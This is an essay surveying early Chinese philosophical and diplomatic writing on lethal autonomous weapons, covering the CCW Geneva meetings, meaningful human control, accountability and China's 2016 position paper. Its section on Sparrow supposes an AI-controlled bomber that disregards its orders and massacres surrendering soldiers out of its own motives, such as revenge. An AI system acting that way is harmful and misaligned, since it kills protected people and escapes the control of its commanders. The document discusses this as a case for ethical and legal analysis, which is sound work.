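# Early Chinese scholarship on lethal autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2016

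## The Geneva meetings and the terms of the debate

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (致命性自主武器系统) are, roughly, weapons that can find and attack a target without a person deciding on that particular attack. Newspapers call them killer robots, and governments have never agreed on a definition. Between 2014 and 2016, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN arms treaty, held three informal meetings about them in Geneva. In the same years, a few scholars in China began to write on the subject. Their known work consists of a small number of ethics papers, and searches have found no article devoted to these weapons in a Chinese law or security journal.

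### The treaty and the laser precedent

The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty whose actual rules are in five protocols. These cover fragments that doctors cannot detect in a wound, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state can accept some protocols and not others, and a new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have agreed to be bound by it. By December 2016, 123 states had joined the convention but only 91 had accepted the fifth protocol, according to the final document of the treaty's fifth review conference, the United Nations' *第五次审查会议最后文件* (2016). The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

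Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the CCW's fourth protocol as a precedent for banning a weapon in advance. The parties adopted this ban on blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used one in war, and in 2016 they noted with relief that still no use had been confirmed.

It is less clear that this success can be repeated with autonomous weapons. The laser protocol regulates lasers by their effect on the eye. It forbids those designed to blind and requires armies to take precautions with the others they use. Autonomy has no comparable outward sign. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016), an essay by a participant in the Geneva talks, illustrates this with the American Reaper drone. An autonomous Reaper would look just like a piloted one, because the difference would be in the software.

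### How the subject reached Geneva

In November 2012 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*. Wareham (2014) describes it in *Report on Activities* as the first in-depth report on lethal autonomous weapons by a non-profit organisation. Mary Wareham works for Human Rights Watch and coordinates the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, so her reports are detailed but written from a campaigner's perspective. Bobillier selected extracts containing the core argument of *Losing Humanity* for a Red Cross teaching casebook. In recent wars fighters have often worn no uniform, and soldiers have had to recognise them by their conduct. Human Rights Watch held that a machine could not sense or interpret the differences in conduct between fighters and civilians.

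Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, was more cautious. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) defined "lethal autonomous robotics", or LARs, as robotic weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Heyns asked states to suspend certain work on them nationally and proposed a high-level panel to work out an international policy. He accepted that robots could sometimes behave better than soldiers, since a robot does not shoot out of panic or revenge and could hold its fire until someone fired at it. But robots are bad at interpreting people's intentions, and he doubted that anyone could turn notions such as common sense and good faith into code. He also thought it might be wrong to give a machine the power of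 life and death, however well it performed.

Heyns presented the report to the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. Twenty states, China among them, responded in what Wareham counts as the first multilateral discussion of the subject. Several, including France, Britain and the United States, wanted the CCW to take it up. On 15 November 2013 the CCW parties agreed, under a French chairman, to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". The meeting would have no power to negotiate, and the chairman would report on the discussion under his own responsibility.

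### Three meetings and a formal group

Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France chaired the first meeting, from 13 to 16 May 2014. By most counts, 87 states took part (Wareham's report has both 87 and 86). Eighteen invited experts, all men, opened sessions on technical, ethical, legal and military questions. Two roboticists, Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey, debated whether anyone should build lethal autonomous weapons. Arkin argued that such weapons might one day save civilians by behaving better than human soldiers, and that a ban was premature, though he supported a moratorium. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan asked for a ban.

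Ninety states attended the second meeting, which Michael Biontino of Germany chaired from 13 to 17 April 2015. The programme now had sessions on the characteristics of the weapons and on transparency. The idea of "meaningful human control", that people must keep real control over individual attacks, dominated the week. Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, lists eighteen states that showed interest in it during the opening debate. France found the phrase too vague, and the United States preferred its own, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

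The third meeting, held from 11 to 15 April 2016 and again chaired by Biontino, drew 95 states and 34 experts. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* reports that the main topics had not changed in three years: definition, human control, responsibility and legal review. Delegates now disagreed about whether they needed a definition before going further. China was among the states that wanted one first, and campaigners suspected those states of stalling. The delegates settled on the idea of a provisional working definition.

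Unlike the earlier meetings, this one had a mandate that allowed the experts to agree by consensus on recommendations to the review conference due that December, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. They recommended setting up a formal body.

The review conference met from 12 to 16 December 2016 and created an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which any state could take part. The group was to meet for ten days in 2017 under the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill and report to the next annual meeting. Its first session would take place in April if the money had arrived by 1 March, and otherwise in August.

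In 2015 the campaigners wanted such a group to start work early enough for the December 2016 conference to open negotiations on a sixth protocol. The conference only set up the group, which had to report but had no mandate to negotiate. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy organization, expected the new group to begin with a working definition and the question of how existing law applies.

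### The rules in dispute

Hardly anyone in Geneva denied that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, applies to autonomous weapons. Participants disagreed about whether a machine could comply with it, and about who would be responsible if it did not.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. A robot patrolling a village would have to tell a farmer carrying a length of pipe from a fighter in ordinary clothes carrying a rifle. Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. An army may not, for example, bring down a full apartment block to destroy one supply truck parked beside it. Speakers at a Red Cross expert meeting in March 2014 considered proportionality the most complex of these rules to apply. The value of a target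 depends on the wider battle and can change within the hour, so a fixed table of values would not work.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An army buying a drone that hunts tanks by their shape would have to find out, before using it in battle, how often it mistakes a school bus for a tank. This is difficult because engineers have no standard method for testing autonomous systems, and test results are less conclusive for less predictable systems.

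Meaningful human control is a proposal and not yet a rule. The campaign group Article 36, named after the review provision, argued for it to delegates in May 2014, as *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* recounts. For example, an officer has such control over a missile fired at a convoy if she can see the convoy, knows that there is a clinic beside the road, and can still call off the missile. France objected that a weapon under meaningful control would by definition not be autonomous, and the campaigners agreed. Wareham considers requiring such control equivalent to banning fully autonomous weapons. That is why she favoured the phrase, and it may be why some governments did not.

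The accountability gap is the worry that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon. If a robot shot soldiers who were trying to surrender, the programmer might not have foreseen the situation, the commander might have had no reason to expect it, and the robot could not stand trial. Heyns took the problem seriously because a commander is traditionally responsible for subordinates' actions only if he knew, or should have known, what they were about to do. He wondered how many commanders would understand the software well enough to meet that test.

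The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes and helps to develop IHL, was less worried. In *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的观点* (2016), a statement of its views for the third meeting, it argued that there can be no responsibility gap as long as a person decided to deploy the weapon and can be held responsible. A commander who fields a system knowing that he cannot predict its behaviour may be criminally reckless, and the state remains liable in any case. Yet the ICRC also conceded that programmers and operators may lack the knowledge or intent that a war crimes conviction requires. This concession is hard to reconcile with its claim that there can be no gap. State liability only partly resolves the conflict, because it does not make any individual criminally responsible.

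### What counts as autonomous

The ICRC also supplied the definition that is easiest to work with. Under this definition, an autonomous weapon system is any weapon system with autonomy in its "critical functions". Those functions are selecting a target (searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it) and attacking it (using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it). A weapon that does both without human intervention is autonomous, regardless of how intelligent it is or how it steers.

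This includes weapons that armed forces already have. Some ships and bases have guns that shoot down incoming missiles by themselves once an operator has switched them on. Loitering munitions circle over an area for a long time and strike when they find a matching target. Heyns mentioned one example, the Israeli Harpy, which seeks out and destroys radar transmitters. Certain torpedoes wait on the seabed and attack on their own. Border sentry guns can in principle also attack on their own, though the ICRC noted that people still controlled their fire remotely.

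The ICRC deliberately defined autonomous weapons broadly so that states could learn from weapons already in use, and above all from the limits that make those weapons tolerable: a single task, targets that are mostly objects rather than people, a restricted area, a restricted time, and a person able to switch the weapon off. It reasoned that problems arise when designers loosen those limits and the effects become hard to foresee.

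By 2016, France was defining these systems more narrowly, as mobile weapons that adapt to their surroundings and have no link at all to the chain of command. No existing weapon meets that definition, and France doubted that any army would want one. A ban based on the French definition would therefore not require any government to give up a weapon, while any limit based on the ICRC's definition would oblige governments to explain how they run their missile defences.

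### The Chinese words

In Chinese, the same dispute concerns the difference between 自动 (zìdòng, literally "self-moving"), meaning automatic, and 自主 (zìzhǔ, "being one's own master"), meaning autonomous. The official Chinese text of Heyns's report, *法外处决、即决处决或任意处决问题特别报告员克里斯托夫·海恩斯的报告* (2013), distinguishes them by environment. A 自动 system, such as a household appliance, runs in an orderly and predictable environment, while a 自主 system can cope with an open and changing one. In the Chinese version of the report on the Red Cross expert meeting, ICRC's *自主武器系统* (2014), a speaker distinguished them by method, saying that 自动 systems follow fixed rules, while 自主 systems reason from probabilities, which brings uncertainty.

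Neither test clearly separates 自动 from 自主. In its 2016 paper, the ICRC reports that many experts see no sharp technical line between "highly automated" (高度自动化) and autonomous. A ship's missile-defence gun is 自主 by the test of who picks the target, but 自动 by the test of how the target is picked. The word 自主 can also describe a person who acts on his or her own will, as "autonomous" can in English, and Heyns warned that "autonomous", when applied to robots, implies neither free will nor moral agency.

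A second pair of terms helps show which debate a text draws on. 致命性自主机器人, "lethal autonomous robots", corresponds to Heyns's LARs and the human rights debate of 2013, while 致命性自主武器系统, "lethal autonomous weapons systems", is the CCW's name. An author's choice between them is a clue to what he or she had been reading, but not proof. The UN's own translators did not settle on a term immediately. In 2013 they translated LARs as 自主机器人杀手, "autonomous robot killers", which is more sensational than Heyns's English. A year later, in *法外处决、即审即决或任意处决问题特别报告员克里斯托夫·海恩斯的报告* (Heyns 2014), they used 致命自主机器人, "lethal autonomous robots", and 自主武器系统, "autonomous weapons systems".

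The legal terms vary too, depending on whose translation one opens:

| English | Chinese text of Heyns, 2013 | Chinese texts of the ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| the weapon | 自主机器人杀手 | 自主武器系统 |
| humanitarian law | 国际人道主义法 | 国际人道法 |
| distinction | 区别 | 区分 |
| proportionality | 相称 | 比例 |
| accountability gap | 责任缺口, 责任真空 | 问责真空 |

Even the treaty has two Chinese names, 《特定常规武器公约》 in UN documents and 《某些常规武器公约》 in the ICRC's 2016 paper. A search of CNKI (China National Knowledge Infrastructure), the main database of Chinese academic journals, under only one set of terms may miss articles that use the other, so the law journals may have published more on the subject than they appear to have.

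Chinese readers also got some key texts late, although the UN issued Heyns's 2013 report in Chinese within weeks. The ICRC published the summary of its March 2014 expert meeting on 9 May 2014, just before the first CCW session, but the Chinese version of the full report is dated November 2017, a year and a half after the last informal meeting. One of the campaigners' arguments for a formal GGE in 2015 was that the UN would then translate its key documents into all the official languages.

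The delay mattered less to scholars who read English and not at all to the officials concerned. Three Chinese government experts had attended the March 2014 meeting. One of them, Niu Yifeng (牛轶峰) of the National University of Defense Technology, spoke in the session on the military usefulness of autonomous weapons.

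## Chinese philosophers on armed robots and responsibility, 2014 to 2016

A Chinese philosopher was collecting material on military robots in September 2013, eight months before the first Geneva meeting. The resulting article, published in 伦理学研究 (*Studies in Ethics*), the journal of the Chinese ethics society, cites web sources accessed on 10 and 20 September. It is probably Du Yanyong's 现代军用机器人的伦理困境 ("The ethical predicament of modern military robots") of 2014.

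He cited 21 works, 19 of them in English. The other two are a survey of the military robot industry and a volume of Einstein in translation. He used the 2012 Human Rights Watch report but not the report Heyns had presented to the UN that May, which was available in Chinese. He also used American press reports about armed sentry robots on the border between the Koreas. He therefore seems to have come to the subject through English-language robot ethics and the news rather than diplomacy.

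Du's references do not show what he concluded, and some could support either side. For example, he cited S. L. A. Marshall and Dave Grossman on how soldiers behave in combat. Frightened soldiers sometimes shoot people they should not, which is a point in favour of robots because they feel no fear. But Grossman writes mainly about most people's reluctance to kill, which robots would also lack. Du also cited Arkin on one side of the main dispute in the Western literature, and Sharkey and Robert Sparrow on the other.

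### Arkin's soldier and Sparrow's bomber

Arkin, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told US Army researchers in September 2014 that his "bottom line" was concern for civilian casualties, as McNally reported in *Seeking the ethical robot* (2014). He argues that robots do not kill out of fear or revenge, as soldiers sometimes do, a point Heyns conceded. If engineers can write the laws of war into a robot's software, it may kill fewer innocent people than a soldier would in the same place. On this argument, the robot only has to do better than the soldier, even if it still makes mistakes. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), in *Robots in War*, also saw a possible advantage in robots' lack of emotion, along with more ordinary benefits such as clearing roadside bombs without risking a soldier's life.

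The technical part of Arkin's proposal is an "ethical governor", which Georgia Tech's *Ethical trap* (2014) describes as a set of algorithms for military robots. The governor checks an attack against coded rules before the weapon fires, and blocks the attack if it would break one. The same notice mentions an experiment by Alan Winfield of Bristol Robotics Laboratory in which a robot had to choose whom to save and froze. Winfield's robot was not a weapon, but his result suggests that rules can fail to produce a decision when one is urgent.

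In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Sparrow asked instead who should be charged when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. In his main example, an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are plainly trying to surrender. The aircraft makes no targeting error, and its orders are clear. It attacks for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or because it wants revenge for other robots that the enemy has destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

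Sparrow's answer depends on what he means by autonomy. For him, a fully autonomous agent acts on ends that it has in some sense chosen for itself, by reasoning from its own experience. Its actions are neither random nor fully predictable, because they depend on its own "beliefs" and "desires", which it can revise. People often use the word more loosely, calling a missile autonomous when it can find its own way to a target after launch. He thought that such weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons.

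If the bomber is autonomous in this strong sense, nobody else can answer for its decision. The more autonomous the machine is, the less fair it is to blame the programmer or the officer who ordered the mission. That leaves the machine, and Sparrow found it difficult to see how anyone could hold a machine responsible. Cogley later called this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*.

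Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He needed this premise because an unpunished crime does not by itself make a weapon immoral. He defended it partly as a matter of respect. Killing people without anyone answering for the decision treats them like vermin, he argued, and their families are owed an account of who killed them and why. He also argued that nobody could prosecute war crimes without identifiable culprits. He accepted that there are accidents in which nobody is to blame, but he objected to weapons that make this the normal case. He thought anti-personnel mines were wrong partly for the same reason.

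The obvious remedy is to have a person approve every attack. The manager of Future Combat Systems, a US Army project to build what the press called a robot army, insisted to Sparrow that this would happen. Sparrow agreed that human approval would avoid the problem for a while but doubted that it would last. Armies want autonomous weapons because they are fast and need few people, and for the same reasons armies will want to remove the person who approves each shot.

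Arkin and Sparrow can both be right about the facts and still disagree. Suppose that soldiers clearing a town would unlawfully kill a hundred civilians and robots would kill ten. Arkin would consider the robots plainly better, but Sparrow would still want to know who is responsible for the ten deaths. His appeal to consequences is weaker in this case, because a main purpose of prosecuting soldiers is to prevent such killings, and the robots have already prevented most of them. His appeal to respect does not depend on the number of deaths, so Arkin's argument does not affect it.

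They may also be talking about different machines. A robot that obeys a fixed set of rules, as Arkin's is supposed to, has not chosen its own ends. By Sparrow's account, the people who wrote the rules and sent the robot out could be responsible for what it did. A bomber that takes revenge would have chosen its own ends, but no army had one in 2016 or was likely to want one. The hard cases are weapons that have no ends of their own but learn, and so behave in ways their makers did not foresee. Sparrow thought that unpredictability alone raised difficult questions. He did not show in the same way that it frees everyone from blame, and it does not free the ICRC's reckless commander.

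### Judging whether a person is a threat

Before Arkin's governor can apply a rule, such as one against shooting civilians, something has to identify who or what is in front of the robot. A paper on military robots from Fudan University in Shanghai, probably written by the philosopher Xu Yingjin in 2016, has two keywords that relate to this problem: isotropy (各向同性) and the ascription of mental states.

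The American philosopher Jerry Fodor called reasoning isotropic if any fact may turn out to bear on any decision, so that nobody can list the relevant facts in advance. For example, a robot guarding a checkpoint at dusk might see a woman running towards it with one hand under her coat. This looks like an attack, because a bomber approached another checkpoint in the same way last week. But it has just started to hail, and everyone in the street is running. The clinic behind the checkpoint closes in five minutes. She may also be running away from shots fired a moment ago.

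A soldier who knew the town might connect these facts without effort. A programmer could add hail and then the clinic's opening hours to the robot's list of relevant facts, but the next case would depend on something else. The robot will take too long if it checks everything it knows, and it will sometimes miss the fact that mattered if it checks only a short list.

Ascribing mental states means explaining what people do by what they believe and want. A robot would need to do this to recognize a threat. The woman is a threat if she intends to attack, but not if she wants help from the soldiers she believes are inside. Her movements could be identical in both cases, and almost anything about her or the town could be evidence of what she has in mind.

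Human Rights Watch had already objected that machines could not interpret the conduct of fighters and civilians. Isotropy would give that objection a deeper basis, because better cameras would not help a machine judge what is relevant. The problem would matter less for a gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles, since it has to deal with only a few kinds of fast-moving object over open water and hardly needs to consider what people are thinking. The difficulty is greatest where soldiers and civilians mix. Human soldiers also misjudge people at checkpoints, so a defender of Arkin could reply that a robot only has to do better than they do.

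People also ascribe mental states to robots, as an operator may when saying that the robot "thought" the woman was armed. If this is only a convenient way of predicting what the machine will do, the machine has no ends of its own, it lacks strong autonomy in Sparrow's sense, and responsibility stays with people. If the robot literally has such thoughts, Sparrow's problem of assigning responsibility returns.

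Neither keyword implies a view on military AI. A philosopher might use isotropy to argue that robots cannot be trusted with a rifle, or that fears of a robot with a will of its own are far-fetched. The Fudan paper's sources do not imply a view either, since they include both Lin and colleagues, who saw large advantages in war robots, and Sharkey, who campaigned against them. Sharkey's *Killing Made Easy* (2012) placed robots at the end of a long series of weapons, from stones to missiles, that have separated fighters from their enemies and made killing easier.

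Xu argues in a later essay on science-fiction films, *阐释的偏差*, that cinema has given the public a false picture of AI and encouraged needless hope and panic. This suggests some impatience with alarm about robots, but it is poor evidence of his views on armed robots in 2016.

### A machine that must do no harm

Wang Donghao, then a doctoral student in philosophy at Nankai University in Tianjin, published a more general paper in the same journal as Du, two months before the first Geneva meeting. In *The Moral Issues Caused by Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2014) asked how people should deal with the moral conflicts that artificial agents, particularly robots, create. His main concern was injury to human beings. He proposed that artificial agents must obey a principle of "do no harm" (不伤害), and that within this limit designers should develop the agents' capacity to make decisions and to control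 themselves morally. He hoped that people and machines would then live together in harmony, which he called "perhaps" the direction of future development.

Wang also recommended joint cognitive systems, in which designers treat a person and a machine as a single unit that perceives and decides. He expected such systems to reduce risks and help determine who is responsible when something goes wrong. In a weapon, for example, software might find a possible target and an officer might judge whether to attack it.

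Wang's two proposals are in tension. The better a machine becomes at deciding for itself, the less the person in the joint system has to do, and Sparrow expected this process to displace human approval. A joint system may also make responsibility harder to assign. If the software marks a man as a fighter and the officer has four seconds to agree, it is unclear who made the decision. The joint system helps only if the officer has enough time and information to disagree.

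Wang's rule, "do no harm", suits a robot nurse much better than a robot soldier because, taken literally, it would forbid any weapon meant to kill people. Arkin's robot needs a principle that permits lawful harm and forbids all other harm, and most of the difficulty is in distinguishing the two.

Soon afterwards in Taiwan, Lai (2017) defended armed robots in a Chinese-language paper, *Military Robot and Just War Tradition*, arguing that war with them fits the just war tradition and is more humane than ground war, missile war, or war with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This partly resembles Arkin's argument about casualties. But Lai's clearest example is the American Predator drone, which a human crew operates remotely. Even if Predators reduce casualties, that is not evidence about machines that pick their own targets.

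### Who should answer for the robot

Sparrow placed even very intelligent machines in a grey area between tools and moral agents. Zhai Zhenming and Peng Xiaoyun, philosophers at Sun Yat-sen University, left little room for such an area in their 2016 essay on AI in general, *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How will 'strong artificial intelligence' change the world?"). They classed the AI of the day, including the Go program AlphaGo, as "weak" and therefore a tool. It "learned" only in a metaphorical sense, and even if it could pass for a person in conversation, this would have nothing to do with having a mind. Losing control of it would be the same type of failure as losing control of an aircraft or a dam. "Strong" AI, in their view, would be a conscious person with the same rights and moral standing as a human being, and they were ready to regard such beings as humanity's descendants.

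They were not writing about weapons, but their division implies that somebody is responsible for what Sparrow's bomber does. If it is a tool, the people who made and used it are responsible, and if it is a person, it can presumably answer for itself, as a human pilot would. The weak point is the assumption that anything conscious also has everything else that matters for blame. Young children are conscious but are not put on trial. The division also does not help much with a tool that behaves unpredictably, because calling it a tool does not settle which of the people involved is at fault.

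Three years after the military robot paper, Du (2017) took up that question directly in *On the Moral Responsibility in Robot Ethics*. He argued that robots cannot bear moral responsibility on their own, however autonomous they become and however well they learn, and that the people and organisations involved with them must bear it. He wanted designers, manufacturers, users and government bodies each to have defined duties, with specific mechanisms for holding them to account. Otherwise he feared "organised irresponsibility" (有组织的不负责任), where many people contribute to an outcome and each can blame someone else.

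The Swedish computer scientist Thomas Hellström had taken the opposite view in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, arguing that a robot's "autonomous power", above all its ability to learn, determines whether responsibility can pass to it. He expected that people would one day blame robots for what they did. This is partly a prediction about people's reactions, and it could come true even if Du is right that blaming the robot is a mistake.

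Du and Sparrow agree that the robot cannot take the blame, but they differ over whether anyone else fairly can. Du supported his view with the legal debate about driverless cars, in which most scholars favoured holding manufacturers, sellers and users responsible rather than the car. This comparison gives his view limited support, because the main question after a car accident is often who should pay, and a court can make a manufacturer pay without finding that anyone there did wrong. A criminal court would still face the problem of knowledge and intent that the ICRC conceded. Even if an army compensated the families of Sparrow's surrendering soldiers, there might be nobody to convict.

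Du could draw a better reply from Sparrow's own wording. Sparrow required that someone "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible" for the decision to kill. Duties fixed in advance could meet the first half of that condition. Before a robot went into action, its manufacturer would vouch for the tests, and a named commander would accept responsibility for whatever it did in a given area. A commander who knowingly took that risk would have less reason to complain of unfairness afterwards. Sparrow might object that signing for a decision is not the same as making it. Still, of the Chinese arguments set out here, Du's comes closest to adding something to the dispute, because it shifts the question from who is guilty after the event to how to organise an army beforehand. Du made the argument about robots in general, and only in 2017, after the informal meetings had ended.

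Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, reassessed the case against autonomous weapons and now based his main objection on respect for enemy soldiers, an idea that had supported the responsibility argument in 2007. Better rules about who answers for a robot would not remove this objection, since a robot could fail to show respect even if a commander took full responsibility for it. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply in the same journal, denied that autonomous weapons differ in this way from weapons that armies already accept. A soldier who fires a long-range missile at people he will never see does not obviously show them more respect than a robot would.

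## The law of war and China's position in Geneva, 2014 to 2016

Chinese lawyers and strategists left even less writing on autonomous weapons than the philosophers did. Searches of theses and military-academy journals have found nothing devoted to the subject. The fullest Chinese treatment of distinction, proportionality, weapons reviews and responsibility from those years is therefore a short paper that diplomats submitted to the CCW in December 2016, after three years of mostly asking questions.

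Some of the legal background comes from writers with broader interests. Sun Wen published an article on China's attitude to the CCW in 2008, five years before the parties took up autonomous weapons. Zhu Lijiang, who reports on Chinese practice in humanitarian law for a yearbook, quoted China in the report for 2014 on balancing military security and humanitarian concerns. A government that weighs these concerns against each other can accept a ban on a weapon it does not need while refusing a ban on one it relies on.

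Almost everything known about what China said at the expert meetings comes from campaigners. Wareham compiled her reports partly from notes by colleagues and by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament project of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which belongs to her coalition. The notes are summaries with a few quoted phrases.

### Doubts about judging a future weapon

China stayed out of the opening debate in May 2014. Its first recorded remark came at the end of that day, when a delegate replied to Arkin in a personal capacity. The delegate worried that "we're trying to design even more lethal ways of killing", according to Wareham, and recalled that the UN General Assembly's first resolution had aimed at general and complete disarmament. (That resolution, of 1946, was in fact about atomic energy and weapons of mass destruction.)

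In the legal session, China asked how anyone could establish the legality of weapons that did not exist, or predict how armies would use them. Three invited lawyers had just told the meeting that existing law could deal with such weapons. China's question made that claim harder to defend, and equally any claim that the weapons were illegal. On the last day China extended the point to weapons reviews, which are difficult to carry out when the weapon's characteristics are unknown. It also objected to campaigners calling it "hesitant" about the CCW talks, and said it had "vigorously contributed" to the decision to hold them. Wareham recorded no Chinese view that week on human control or on a ban.

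### Alarm and awkward questions in 2015

The delegation said much more in April 2015. It called the prospect of "cold-blooded killing" by autonomous weapons worrying, and thought it better to take precautions than to deal with the aftermath. It asked one speaker about swarms, which it pictured as a mass of weapons attacking a country or city like insects. It feared that the weapons would upset the world's strategic balance, because developing countries would not have them and would become their victims. China was speaking as a possible target, or on behalf of possible targets, and it complained that few developing countries were present.

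China asked what the inherent feature of lethal autonomous weapons was, if not intelligence. It said that because they were a "future system", nobody could yet conclude whether they would be conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction. The classification also mattered for procedure, because the CCW deals only with conventional weapons. China also asked whether the CCW was the only place to discuss the subject.

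China took an unusual view of existing law. It called autonomous weapons an entirely new phenomenon and said states could not take for granted that humanitarian law applied to them automatically, because assuming so might legitimise them. Switzerland, by contrast, welcomed what it took to be a common understanding that international law "fully applies" to these weapons. China's reasoning seems to be that rules on how to use a weapon imply that there is a lawful way to use it. But if the existing rules did not apply, autonomous weapons would be less restricted than any others until states agreed on new rules.

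China acknowledged that many states liked the idea of meaningful human control, but warned the meeting not to count other states' silence as support.

China came closest to favouring a ban in the session on law. Two of the invited speakers, William Boothby and Eric Talbot Jensen, had rejected a ban and recommended weapons reviews under Article 36 instead. China asked them what the "downside of a ban" would be, and why states had created the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention when Article 36 already existed. This was probably China's best legal argument in the three years, because a review can only test a weapon against existing law and cannot create a prohibition that states have not yet agreed on.

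Still, Wareham recorded these as questions, and China did not answer them itself. China called greater transparency about what governments were developing "premature", as did India, Belarus and Russia.

### Was China calling for a ban?

In October 2015 autonomous weapons came up in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament. *Concern & support at First Committee* (2015), by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, includes an extract from China's statement of 9 October. In the extract, China warned in general terms about the military use of new technology but did not mention autonomous weapons. It wanted states to stop "pursuing absolute military advantage" and to check the arms race in high technology.

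The only record found for 26 October is a two-sentence note by Reaching Critical Will. According to the note, China was concerned about lethal autonomous weapons and thought that international law should apply. This looks like a retreat from what China said in April, but the note is too short to show whether China meant the existing law of war or a new treaty.

The CCW parties met on 12 and 13 November to decide whether to continue the talks. Ambassador Fu Cong spoke for China on the first day, and the delegation spoke again in the next day's session on autonomous weapons, according to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2015). China repeated its concern that applying humanitarian law to all weapons could imply that even those that should not exist were legitimate. Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and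 killer robots* also lists China among the states that called for a ban, along with Cuba, Pakistan, Zambia and Zimbabwe, and among those that wanted more formal talks.

It is doubtful that China had called for a ban. In June 2016 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published a list of the fourteen states that supported one. The list included Cuba, Pakistan and Zimbabwe, but not China. The campaign would have wanted to include a permanent member of the Security Council, and its coordinator had access to the same colleagues' notes. Most likely China had spoken favourably of prohibition without committing itself.

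### April 2016

China sent one of the larger delegations to the third expert meeting, with several members from Beijing. Wareham wrote that China had spent much of the week reacting to other states without explaining its own position on dealing with the weapons or developing them.

Ten countries gave detailed definitions of a lethal autonomous weapons system. China, India and Russia declined to do so, and China asked whether the meeting could find something "agreeable to all" on the weapons' functions, characteristics, effectiveness, targets and conditions of use. Yet Kania (2018) reports in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the Chinese military's 2011 dictionary of terms had defined something similar, an "artificial intelligence weapon" that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The term is not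 the CCW's, and a dictionary entry does not bind a government. But the entry suggests that China found it harder to accept a description that might have legal consequences than to describe such weapons.

China took a more definite position on weapons reviews than it had before. It saw some value in them but criticised their "deficiencies" as "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms", and asked whether biological and cyber weapons had gone through a review before use. Brazil agreed with China's comments. On responsibility, China only asked how anyone could ensure responsibility for a faulty system if programmers are responsible for their products.

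China also repeated a proposal to ban "certain evil weapons" pre-emptively, which Wareham dates to the 2015 expert meeting. The word "certain" leaves open which weapons China meant, which may be why the campaign did not add China to its list two months later.

The final recommendations used the phrase "appropriate human involvement", an awkward compromise between "meaningful human control" and the wording the United States preferred. China said it was not satisfied with the recommendations but could live with them.

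### The position paper of December 2016

The Chinese delegation (2016), in its position paper of 12 December for the fifth review conference, called a definition of lethal autonomous weapons the "precondition and basis" for discussing anything else. It wanted states to agree on how to measure levels of autonomy, how automation, autonomy and remote control differ, and what part people play. It said the human role needed a strict definition, which "vague concepts" such as human judgement, the American phrase, or meaningful human control, the campaigners' phrase, could not replace, but it did not offer a phrase of its own.

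The delegation also wanted to distinguish civilian from military uses, offensive from defensive, anti-personnel from auxiliary, and lethal from non-lethal. It did not specify which of these a treaty should cover. Each distinction could exclude a class of weapons from a treaty, so one limited to offensive weapons, for example, would leave out the missile-defence guns that the ICRC's definition includes.

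On existing law, China had moved. The delegation now accepted that humanitarian law should "in principle" govern the use of these weapons. It named the Geneva Conventions, their 1977 protocols, and the principles of distinction, proportionality and restriction (the idea that an army's choice of weapons is not unlimited). But it saw three difficulties:

- It was doubtful whether such a weapon could distinguish between lawful and unlawful targets.
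- Such a weapon could not make proportionate decisions.
- It would be difficult to hold anyone accountable for its use.

The delegation gave no reasons for these judgements. In this passage it only doubted that the systems could meet the requirement of distinction, but later it wrote that they "cannot effectively distinguish between soldiers and civilians". Both statements are surprisingly confident, given that the delegation itself said that the weapons had no agreed definition and that most states thought they did not exist. In 2014 China had asked how anyone could judge the legality of such weapons.

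The delegation then spoke of a "legal gap", but it is not obvious where the gap is. If a machine cannot make proportionate decisions, existing law already forbids armies from letting it make them where civilians are at risk. The delegation's comments on weapons reviews suggest an answer. It granted that reviews were useful, but they vary from state to state and their results are not binding. One army could therefore approve a weapon that another would reject as unable to tell civilians from fighters. Nobody would have the authority to settle the matter, whereas a treaty could settle it for every state that joined.

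China therefore supported a legally binding protocol on "issues related to the use" of the weapons, like the one on blinding lasers. This was a clearer commitment to new law than anything in the notes from the expert meetings.

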